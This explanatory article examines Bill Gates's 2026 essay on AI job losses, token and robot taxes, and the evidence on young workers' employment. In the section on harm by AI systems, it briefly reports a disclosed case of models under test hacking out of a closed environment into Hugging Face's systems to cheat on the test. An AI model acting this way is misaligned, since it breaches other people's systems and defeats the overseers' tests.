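# Bill Gates's August 2026 essay on the AI transition: taxes on AI tokens and robots, and "Human Reserved" jobs

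## What did Gates publish, and why did he write it?

On 26 August 2026 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, published an essay about artificial intelligence (AI), *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), on his personal website, Gates Notes. It has a longer headline, "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical," and a subtitle calling for a plan to make sure the good outweighs the bad. The Wall Street Journal counted 5,784 words, according to a list of coverage compiled by the Seattle technology news site GeekWire. An abridged version, Gates's *Guest essay*, appeared on the columnist Stu Bykofsky's website, and the Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran long translated extracts as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026).

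Gates argues that AI will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented" or "the worst source of injustice", depending on decisions governments have barely begun to consider. He asks how to keep AI from widening the gap between rich and poor, and how to protect people who could lose their livelihoods or their sense of control over the future. He writes that answering these questions should be the world's top priority.

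Gates opens by explaining why people underestimate AI, then describes three risks: permanent job losses, more power for people (and perhaps AI systems) to do harm, and damage to children's development and human relationships. After discussing the benefits, he proposes new national and international institutions to manage the transition, a category of "Human Reserved" work that society keeps for people even when machines could do it, and a tax on AI tokens and robots.

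Gates closes the essay with his own plans, which Alexander (2026) reproduces in *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto*. He promises to raise AI with lawmakers on every visit to Washington, to press the subject with foreign leaders and the people building AI models, and to write about it regularly. The Gates Foundation will promote beneficial uses, including in Africa, and Breakthrough Energy, a company he founded, will use AI to help firms develop cheap clean energy. He has kept at least part of the promise about lawmakers. In early December 2026, he urged the incoming Congress to take seven steps in its first 100 days in *My open letter to Congress about AI*. The steps, which Marsano (2026) lists in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, include considering tax incentives that favour workers over automation.

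### Three terms behind the tax proposal

A *token* is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. A short, common word is often one token, while a long or rare word may be split into several. AI companies use tokens to track usage and bill customers (Hutchinson, 2026, *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*). For example, if a company charged $10 per million tokens, producing a 2,000-token report would cost two cents.

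A *payroll tax* is a tax on wages that mainly funds social insurance, such as public pensions. Employers usually pay part of it. In the United States the employer's share is 7.65 percent of most wages, so a company that pays someone $50,000 a year owes another $3,825 in tax.

*Expensing* means deducting the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year a company buys it. If a company with a profit of $300,000 buys a robot for $100,000 and expenses it, the company pays tax on $200,000 that year. Without expensing, it has to spread the deduction over several years, for example $20,000 a year for five years. The total deduction is the same, but the company gets the tax saving sooner with expensing.

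Gates complains that an employer pays payroll tax on a new worker but can usually write off a new robot immediately.

### Harm by people, and perhaps by AI systems

Gates acknowledges that information about making bombs, biological weapons and computer viruses was online long before AI entered the mainstream. He worries that AI makes it much easier to act on that information, and that criminals with very limited skills will be able to target individuals, companies and governments. He expects most people to feel this through fraud, disinformation, surveillance and deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio that pass for real).

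Gates argues that cyberattacks will pose a serious danger for some years, even if defenders eventually catch up, because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can repair all the weaknesses. An AI model that can find a software flaw for the company that wants to fix it can also find that flaw for a criminal, and nobody has managed to separate the two uses.

He sees the same problem in biology. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks*, quotes his warning that AI will bring lifesaving drugs and vaccines but will also make it easier to design a deadly new disease. In an interview with GeekWire, he said governments should require monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, including free models, and the rules should stop a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring.

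Gates adds that AI tools will strengthen those who already have a great deal of power, as well as people with little power who want to do harm. Autonomous weapons would let governments use deadly force without a person taking part in the decision, and monitoring or manipulating public opinion would become cheaper and more effective.

Gates says least about AI systems that cause harm on their own, noting that they already occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend. Pringle cites a recent case, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026. Models under test had hacked out of a closed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. No criminal was directing them. Gates's "perhaps" about this risk therefore looks cautious, at least for computer intrusions.

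### Children and human relationships

Gates draws on his own childhood to explain his concern about AI companions, chatbots that serve as friends or partners. He had few friends in Seattle, and learning to relate to different kinds of people took hard work and a lot of help from his mother. He doubts he would have made the effort if he had had an AI companion, which is always available, never gets angry and talks in ways the user already finds comfortable. He thinks these qualities could make companions highly addictive, and that children who rely on them would miss what people learn from dealing with each other. He borrows a comparison from *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book about social media and childhood, which likens children who face small risks to young trees exposed to wind.

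He also expects AI to magnify harms already seen with social media, such as compulsive use, lost sleep and cyberbullying. He does not want to wait another generation before taking them seriously. Gates mentions measures to protect children online in Australia, the United Kingdom and Norway, and stricter ones in China, where regulations forbid AI companions from posing as a minor's relative or romantic partner.

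*Bill Gates' Stark Warning on AI in Education* (Walsh, 2026) describes two studies that Gates uses as evidence. It appeared in Education Week, which receives money from the Gates Foundation. In one study, researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon looked at more than 1,100 people who use AI companions. Those with smaller social networks were the most likely to turn to a chatbot for company, and the heavier and more emotionally personal their use became, the worse they felt. The other study, from 2025, linked heavier AI use to less critical thinking, most strongly among younger people.

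Both results are associations, and in either case causation could run the other way. People who already feel bad may seek out chatbots more often, and people who dislike effortful thinking may hand more of it to AI. The findings are a reason to investigate, and perhaps to be careful with children in the meantime, but they do not establish that AI caused the decline. Gates accordingly writes that AI "could" stunt children's development.

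### The benefits he expects

Gates discusses the benefits of AI at length and considers maximising them as important as limiting the harms. He expects AI to speed up research, for instance by searching the scientific literature on cancer or nuclear energy for patterns a person might miss and by helping to choose the most promising experiments. Smaller companies could then compete with organisations that have far larger research budgets.

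On health, Gates starts with the many small American hospitals that have no specialist on site to diagnose emergencies quickly. He cites Viz.ai, a system that analyses scans for strokes and other urgent conditions and helps medical teams coordinate care. Nearly 2,000 US hospitals use it. He also expects AI to help family doctors make better diagnoses and stay in touch with patients between visits, and to help patients understand test results and complicated medicine schedules.

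Gates expects AI to have its fastest effect in low-income countries on farming. Most farmers there lack reliable weather forecasts and good advice on seeds, soil, and crop and livestock disease. He predicts that they will soon get better advice than even the richest farmers get today, and their output will rise substantially. This is a bold forecast, whereas the hospital software is already in wide use.

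Gates discusses public services because he has met American families who felt overwhelmed by the forms for health insurance, student aid and food assistance. AI could simplify the process, so people get help sooner and agencies run more efficiently.

Gates hopes AI will free teachers to work with students one on one or in small groups, and show them where a whole class is struggling. He wants students to have tools that preserve "productive struggle", researchers' term for the mental work that builds understanding. When a student first meets an idea, the AI explains it fully and offers both questions and answers. When it later checks comprehension, it withholds the answer and helps the student work it out. Gates also warns that AI could lead many people to learn less, so in his view much depends on whether schools choose tools that withhold answers at the right time.

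Gates thinks these gains will not reach everyone automatically, so governments and philanthropies will have to make sure that poorer people and poorer countries share in them. In 2023, PC Gamer reported, he was already saying that AI would matter especially in poor countries, where the vast majority of deaths of children under five occur. He still expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, because doctors, teachers and farm advisers are so scarce there. He told GeekWire that job losses will hit rich countries first.

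### Why he wrote it

The immediate reason Gates gives for writing is that he believes the industry is now passing every point at which people in AI had said for years that they would stop and think hard. He told GeekWire that these points were making it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, building machines that people depend on emotionally, wiping out large numbers of jobs, and losing control of the technology. He had expected loss of control to be many years away.

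His own surprise at the technology also played a part. The New York Times interviewed him the week before publication. Its article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), describes three times a technical advance stunned him. In 1980 he saw a graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that led to the modern personal computer. In 2022 OpenAI's leaders visited him at home and showed him the then-unreleased technology behind ChatGPT. In 2026 he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic.

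The last of these is new since spring 2023, when Gates wrote in *The Age of AI has Begun* that he had seen only two revolutionary demonstrations in his lifetime. It also affected him more personally, because coding is the subject he knows best and he now considers such tools better at it than he is, "in a meaningful sense".

His public tone has changed a good deal over the same period. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that he dismissed fears that AI could take over the world and destroy humanity. His January 2026 annual letter, covered by Fortune (2026), warned about AI in the hands of bad actors but was still hopeful about health care and education. In August he told Axios that the current course had "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" (*Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, 2026). He was also gloomier about timing in that interview than in the essay. The essay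 describes benefits and problems arriving at the same time, but he told Axios that the good effects would be slow and the bad ones, apart from robots, were imminent. He told GeekWire that he found it unnatural to think of innovation as a possible net negative, and that he grew more alarmed the more he wrote.

### His interests, and his view of a slowdown

Gates discloses a financial stake in the subject. PyTorchKR's *빌 게이츠가 본 AI 전환기의 세 가지 위험과 대응책* (2026), a Korean summary of the essay for software developers, reports that he made a great deal of money from the technology industry and still has financial ties to it, although he has diversified his holdings. The foundation he chairs works with Microsoft and other AI companies. He states that his investment profits go to the foundation, and he leaves readers to judge whether any of this biases his view. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About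 AI* notes that he left Microsoft's board in 2020.

These ties give him little financial reason to exaggerate AI's dangers, since a tax on AI use would probably hurt companies he has invested in. They give readers more reason to be cautious about his claims of AI's benefits, some of which his foundation is promoting alongside AI companies. Gates conceded to the New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger because of his wealth and his years as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive.

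Gates writes that he would likely support "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", but he does not expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives to move at full speed are too strong. Hutchinson contrasts this with a 2023 interview in which Gates seemed to reject a pause because pausing only "the good guys" would probably be self-defeating. The two positions are closer than this contrast suggests, since Gates objected in 2023 to a pause that some developers would ignore, and the plan he says he would support is global. In the meantime, he proposes a more limited slowdown. The tax on tokens and robots would slow the replacement of workers "a little", while the purely beneficial uses of AI, such as cheaper medicine and education, would continue at full speed.

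## Why does Gates think this time is different from past automation?

Gates accepts that past breakthroughs created more jobs than they eliminated. He told the New York Times that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him, that he is "staking everything I know" on that claim. His argument has five premises:

1. AI can substitute for human thinking. When American jobs shifted from farms to offices, the new jobs required human cognition. AI can now do much of that work, and Gates expects it to become substantially better than people at many tasks.
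2. AI spreads quickly. The personal computer took about 20 years to change how people worked. AI runs on devices people already own, and they can instruct it in plain language.
3. AI reaches all sectors at about the same time, so no industry has room for the workers another one sheds.
4. Price competition forces firms to adopt it. Once one company uses AI or robots to lower its prices, rivals have to follow, and start-ups will do it if established firms do not.
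5. AI will eventually do some jobs with almost no errors. Companies can then let it work without a person checking.

Gates illustrates the danger with a worker who earns $20 an hour and loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. A company that switches to robots can undercut its rivals and still make more money, so an owner who would prefer to keep the staff may lose the business. The example also fits his expectation that rich countries will lose jobs first, since a robot that costs $10 an hour saves nothing where people earn $3 an hour.

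Gates compares the result with the Great Depression. US unemployment was roughly 25 percent in 1933 and stayed in double digits for much of the following decade, then fell as demand, investment and growth returned. Gates thinks AI may not push unemployment that high, but he does not expect its effect to fade when the economy recovers. In the 1930s employers laid people off because customers had stopped buying, and they hired again when customers came back. A firm that has replaced its clerks with software has no reason to rehire them when orders pick up. Whether this kind of unemployment happens depends on whether Gates's premises are true.

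Serious Insights' *Bill Gates and AI Turbulence* lists six assumptions behind Gates's forecast and calls it a scenario rather than a baseline. If each assumption had an independent 80 percent chance of being right, all six would hold only about 26 percent of the time. But the assumptions are not independent, because more reliable AI would also spread faster. Gates also does not need all six to hold, since office workers could still lose their jobs if robots fell short of expectations.

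### How automation has created jobs before

Automation can create work through lower prices, through new tasks, and through what economists call comparative advantage.

When machines make a product cheaper to produce, its price usually falls and people buy more of it. Whether the industry then needs more workers depends on how much more they buy. Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, notes that the labour needed to build a car fell nearly fourfold between 1910 and 1930, so car makers had to sell about four times as many cars to keep the same number of workers. They sold far more than that because cheaper cars reached families who had never owned one. Mills says that in the 1960s, automation raised car production but lowered employment. Most American households already had a car by then, so lower costs attracted fewer new buyers. Even when an industry needs fewer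 workers, customers can spend what they save on other things and create jobs elsewhere.

Automation also creates tasks that nobody did before. Cars created work for mechanics, driving instructors and motel staff. Mills argues that most people today work in kinds of jobs that did not exist in the past, and that it is normal and good for old kinds to disappear.

Comparative advantage can keep people in work even when machines are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce. Suppose a machine can write 10 reports or answer 20 calls in an hour, while a person can write one report or answer 10 calls. A firm with one of each needs 20 calls answered in that hour. If the machine spends the whole hour on calls, the person can write one report. If the person answers 10 calls instead, the machine can answer the other 10 in half an hour and write five reports in the remaining time. The firm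 therefore gets more done by keeping the person on the phones, even though the machine answers calls twice as fast.

If machines can do the new tasks too, they stop creating jobs for people, because a company that invents a service can give the work to a machine from the start. Lower prices still raise sales, but the extra sales create jobs only where some step needs a person.

Comparative advantage still applies, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. If the machine in the example costs $10 an hour, it answers calls for 50 cents each, so a person who answers 10 calls an hour cannot earn more than $5 an hour. The worker in Gates's example could keep the job by accepting less than $10 an hour, which is below the legal minimum wage in much of the United States. As machines get cheaper, the most a person can charge falls.

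Gates allows for some of this in software engineering, where he expects lower costs to create new demand. He therefore expects smaller net job losses there than in other fields, as long as people remain better at some tasks, such as design. If AI did 80 percent of the work on each program, customers would have to order five times as much software to keep the same number of engineers busy. That is conceivable, since many small firms cannot afford custom software today. A fivefold increase is harder to imagine for loan assessment, another job Gates mentions, because cheaper assessments would not make people want five times as many loans.

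### Thinking, and working without a checker

Recent results from OpenAI support Gates's point about thinking. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, reports on the company's own agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. In October, they completed unaided an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. AI research is the kind of skilled work that office workers might once have hoped to move into.

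The agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but only 25 percent for writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Gates acknowledges that AI models make mistakes, but says researchers are quickly fixing this by building models that check their own work. The doubling in seven months supports his claim that progress is fast, but a 46 percent success rate is still far from almost no errors. Small errors also add up in long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time, unless it catches its own errors.

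Gates expects the biggest change for workers when AI no longer needs supervision. But employers could cut jobs well before then. Suppose a report takes a person three hours to write and 10 minutes to check, and AI gets 46 percent of reports right. An employee who checks every report and rewrites the bad ones will spend an average of about 107 minutes per report instead of 180. The firm then needs about 40 percent less labour to produce the same number of reports, even though the AI gets more than half of them wrong.

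The saving disappears when checking is slow. If it takes three hours to check the report, using AI takes longer than writing it by hand. Some legal arguments and medical diagnoses are slow to check because the checker has to redo most of the reasoning. Gates's premise about error-free work therefore matters most in jobs where mistakes are hard to spot. Employers can cut jobs sooner than his argument implies if mistakes are easy to spot.

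### Speed and breadth

Companies can start using AI more easily than they could start using personal computers. They had to buy PCs and teach their staff to use them, whereas an employee can open an AI model on an existing laptop and type a request. Companies still have to reorganise work around AI, connect it to their records and decide who answers for its mistakes. Robots are harder to adopt because someone has to build, deliver, install and maintain each one.

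Mills thinks Gates underrates how sudden earlier changes felt. For thousands of years no message travelled faster than a horse, and then the telegraph sent messages at the speed of light. He also argues that AI has far to go to match earlier gains in productivity. By his figures, the labour needed to make a car fell by about 7 percent a year for 20 years, and the labour needed for a ton of steel fell even more, sevenfold. These are good reasons to doubt that AI's speed is unique, but they don't address Gates's point about thinking, because the telegraph could not write the messages it carried.

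The pace matters because careers are long. The American move from farms to offices took generations, so much of the change happened as children chose different work from their parents. In a passage that Mills quotes, Gates expects law, customer service, software and manufacturing to feel AI's impact over about a decade. If people work for 40 years, roughly a quarter of the workers in an occupation retire each decade. The occupation can therefore shrink by a quarter in a decade without dismissals if employers stop hiring, which mostly hurts the young. Gates believes young workers are already losing out in the jobs most vulnerable to AI. If the occupation shrinks by half in that decade, employers also have to dismiss people in mid-career.

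Gates's claim that AI will hit all sectors at once is too strong for the next few years. AI's abilities are uneven even within OpenAI, and Gates expects customer support, software engineering and paralegal work to be among the first jobs affected. He expects robots to compete in construction and hospitality by the end of the decade. He also expects most new jobs to require skills that take many years to learn, which limits how much workers can gain by switching sectors. A paralegal who lost her job could retrain as an electrician, but the apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so if she started now she would qualify at about the time Gates expects robots to compete for construction work.

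### Price competition

Competition does push firms towards cheaper methods, as Gates says, but it also weakens his case in one respect. If rivals force each other to pass on their savings, customers pay less and have more to spend, which is how automation created many jobs in the past. Gates expects the benefits to go to a small group instead. That could happen if the companies selling AI and robots face less competition than the companies buying them. Lower prices would also do little to help people who had lost their wages.

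How fast competition works depends on what the machines cost, and the best AI is not yet cheap. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000. A machine that cost $10 an hour would cost $80 for an eight-hour day. The comparison is rough, because a researcher can run many agents at once and get far more than one person's work from them. Still, an employer replacing a $20-an-hour worker would need something much cheaper than what the researchers use.

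### Are robots ready?

Gates admits that robots are behind AI and predicts only that "smart" robots will begin to compete with people on some physical tasks by the end of the decade. He thinks many Americans do not realise how fast robots with skilful hands are advancing, because much of the best work is happening abroad, mainly in China, and because viral videos show robots dancing badly.

In November 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced a factory trial that suggests this competition could start early. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model kept track of the job while another controlled the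 arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

That still means one failure in 25, and on a production line someone has to notice and fix each one. DeepMind called the trial a proof of concept and did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. Without the speed, nobody can work out whether the robot was cheaper than a person.

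Sorting brackets is also easier than many jobs people do with their hands. humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that with the model's predecessor, a robot with five-fingered hands screwed in a light bulb in 36 percent of attempts and tied a rubbish bag in 44 percent. A robot with simple grippers had a 79 percent success rate at sorting tools into sets. DeepMind says the new model's success rates are 30 to 100 percent higher than its earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even if the rate for the light bulb doubled, the robot would fail more than a quarter of the time.

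General-purpose language models can now control robots too. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave such models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

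The short practice matters as much to Gates's argument as the score. New tasks have created jobs partly because people could learn them long before anyone built a machine to do them. If a robot needs only five attempts to learn a task, that head start shrinks.

Real robots do worse than simulated ones, but they are improving fast. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on two-armed robots, running each of 16 tasks 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) says GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot and the first to spread out a T-shirt on this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

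Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot tests. On five of them, the best system in November could do 43 percent of tasks at least 80 percent of the time, up from 25 percent three months earlier. The previous rise, from 17 to 25 percent, had taken a year. Language models now hold the top two places in the paper's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. This strengthens Gates's claim about breadth, because improving a single model can now threaten desk jobs and physical jobs at once.

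Playground also finds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace continues, it projects that within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test, taking minutes and costing about $12 per task. At that price, a robot would be cheaper than a worker paid $20 an hour only for tasks that take the worker more than 36 minutes. Gates's $10-an-hour robot therefore requires lower costs as well as better skills.

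### Huang's reply

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, expects the opposite. "When companies are more productive, they don't lay off people, they hire more people," he said in a television interview no more than two days after the essay appeared, as Pringle (2026) reports in *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. He reasons that most companies want to grow, and higher profits let them invest in growth. He believes AI will create more jobs than it removes, on a scale never seen before, though he also expects it to disrupt many jobs and says the affected workers will need support. He has a large interest in the question because Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on.

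Huang's claim is plausible for a single successful company, but it does not follow for a whole economy, because a productive firm often grows by taking customers from rivals, who then lay people off. According to Mills, output rose and employment fell in the car industry of the 1960s.

Huang would be right only if customers wanted much more of what AI makes cheaper, companies needed people to supply it, and workers learned the new jobs before their savings ran out. Gates would be right only if machines learned new tasks about as quickly as companies invented them, did them for less than human wages, and did so in enough industries that displaced workers had few other jobs to move to. OpenAI's results and the robot tests show that machines are moving towards Gates's conditions but do not yet meet them, especially on cost and reliability.

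Huang's view has some historical support. President John F. Kennedy called maintaining full employment while automation replaced workers "the major domestic challenge of the Sixties", and US unemployment then fell over the decade. But the machines of the 1960s could not do most of the office and service jobs that were growing. Gates's argument depends on AI being able to do the jobs that grow next.

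Huang and Gates could also both be right, at different times. Huang expects AI to create a lot of skilled manual work and has said that plumbers and electricians will be in high demand to build data centres. Those jobs can grow while robots remain slow and clumsy. But Gates expects robots to start competing for work in construction and other industries by 2030, and a finished data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build.

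## What do the job figures show so far?

American data show no general loss of jobs to AI, but they do show employers hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

Gates writes that since generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) came into wide use, employment has fallen significantly among young workers in the fields most open to automation, but not among their older colleagues. He expects the trend to continue and spread. His description matches the findings of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by economists at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They first released the study in August 2025 and published an updated version two weeks before Gates's essay.

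### How the Stanford study works

The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The economists kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, leaving 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. This sample is large enough to follow workers of one age in one type of job, whereas most surveys are too small for this. It overrepresents large firms and occupations that AI can affect. About 30 percent of the records lacked a job title, and the economists filled some of these gaps from the same worker's other records.

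The economists measured exposure to AI using scores from earlier research, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by average score, with software development in the most exposed group and cleaning in the least. The scores measure what AI could do in a job, so an occupation can rank high even if few of its employers use AI.

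The main comparison is between workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups and workers of the same age in the other three. This removes the influence of anything that affects all young workers equally, such as a general shortage of first jobs. Older workers provide a second check, because a drop in demand for what exposed occupations produce should have hurt them too. Instead, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

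### What "19 percent below" means

The main finding is that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. If each group had started with 1,000 workers, the exposed group would have ended with 890 and the less exposed group with 1,100, leaving the exposed group 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace. On data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

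Of those 210 jobs, 110 existed in 2022 and the other 100 were never created. The gap opened because firms hired fewer newcomers, not because they dismissed 110 people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and least exposed occupations, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed.

The measure can also overstate how much work young people have lost. If 50 people who would have become junior programmers train as electricians instead, the exposed group falls from 1,000 to 950 and the other group rises from 1,000 to 1,050. The exposed group is then 9.5 percent smaller than the other, although everyone has a job. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. But employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent, so young workers still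 did worse than older ones.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their results are not estimates of AI's effect, and they give reasons for and against blaming AI for the gap.

Their best evidence that AI matters comes from how people use it. Anthropic's index of requests to its Claude models separates those that hand over a task from those where the user works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over, and the link weakens steadily with age. Working with the model shows no such link for young workers, and is associated with slightly faster job growth for people over 40. The decline was also steepest in the states with the most Claude use per worker.

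Critics offer other explanations. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reported in June, while others pointed to over-hiring by technology companies, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Interest rates started rising in March 2022, and job advertisements for the most exposed occupations peaked that spring, more than half a year before ChatGPT was released. A hiring freeze also affects the youngest workers most. Firms that stop hiring still have 40-year-old employees because existing staff age into that group, but almost all 22-year-old employees are new recruits.

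Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how far young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms ADP has followed since 2018, so its figures differ slightly from the headline 19 percent.

| Adjusted for | Relative fall, Nov 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | 95 percent margin of error |
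|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, the adjustment is based on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it could miss how higher rates hit software companies and banks in 2022. Over-hiring in technology is a weaker explanation, because excluding computer occupations barely changes the result and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

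Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. New recruits may learn less when their colleagues are at home, which would make them less attractive to hire. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. They used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls. When the Stanford team applied a similar method to ADP's data, the link with AI remained, so the results probably differ because the data do.

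Adjusting for education matters most, because it halves the gap and leaves a result that could be due to chance. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35 percent graduates. If the pandemic left students less well prepared for work, the effect would appear in graduate jobs with or without AI. But AI may be especially good at what universities teach, such as standard methods and facts from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The gap also appears among occupations with few graduates, where poorer university teaching cannot be the main reason.

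Another reason for doubt is that the decline began about two years before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot have started it. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It lost that gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and has fallen by about 17 more points since, a rate of roughly five points a year in both periods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that a return to normal would have stopped at the pre-pandemic level. That rules out a simple rebound, but a longer decline in demand for junior office staff would produce the same pattern.

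The national effect may also be smaller than ADP's figures suggest. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in ADP's data but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and that smaller gap could be chance. The gaps are similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ mainly on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing better than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain some of the difference.

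AI is therefore a plausible cause of part of the decline, especially in office industries, but nobody has established how large a part. Gates reports the pattern correctly. His prediction that it will continue goes beyond the study, which contains no forecast, though Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

### Studies that find little or no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the harm to young people that Gates and others expected this year. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, and focused on June to August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people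 without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

This contradicts the Stanford result less directly than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and took a job in a café counts as employed in the survey but is missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's data. The survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could easily miss a modest increase. Still, if AI had already shut large numbers of graduates out of work altogether, the summer figures would probably have shown it.

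*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's index to identify those where people use AI most. Edlich and Slok found no detectable change in employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations with heavy use. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found falling employment among young workers and little change in base pay.

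The employment results are easier to reconcile than the wage results. Apollo's researchers looked at whole occupations, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, so a fall among them would hardly affect the total. The wage effect was largest among service workers (24.3 percent) and the lowest paid, and absent among top earners, even though many of them use AI heavily. Low-paid workers' wages grew unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and the end of those shortages might explain some of the slowdown.

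Wage data from another source fit the Stanford account better. An economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, whose work Fortune (2026) covered in March, found that employers now pay a larger premium for experience in AI-exposed occupations. He argues that AI easily automates book learning, which is most of what a new graduate offers, but does poorly with knowledge that people pick up on the job. If he is right, the first harm from AI would be a loss of entry-level jobs, and the number of experienced workers would fall only years later.

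### Unemployment and productivity

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put US unemployment at 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Among graduates aged 25 and over, it was 2.4 percent, down from 2.9 percent. Both rates are low, and graduates hold many of the office jobs that Gates expects AI to take.

The total unemployment rate is a poor measure of entry-level jobs, however. In ADP's sample, young workers in the two most exposed occupation groups made up less than 6 percent of employees in 2022. If that share held nationally and every young worker missing from those occupations were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about one percentage point higher. Many of them have found other work, so the actual effect would be smaller. The graduate rate excludes people under 25.

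Unemployment also fell partly because fewer people were looking for work. The labour force (everyone who has a job or is seeking one) shrank by about a million over the year, and the number of people with jobs fell by 123,000. If that million had stayed in the labour force and failed to find work, the unemployment rate would have been 4.6 percent. There is little sign that they left because of AI. Only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Much of the fall in participation had also happened by January, whereas AI has spread throughout the year.

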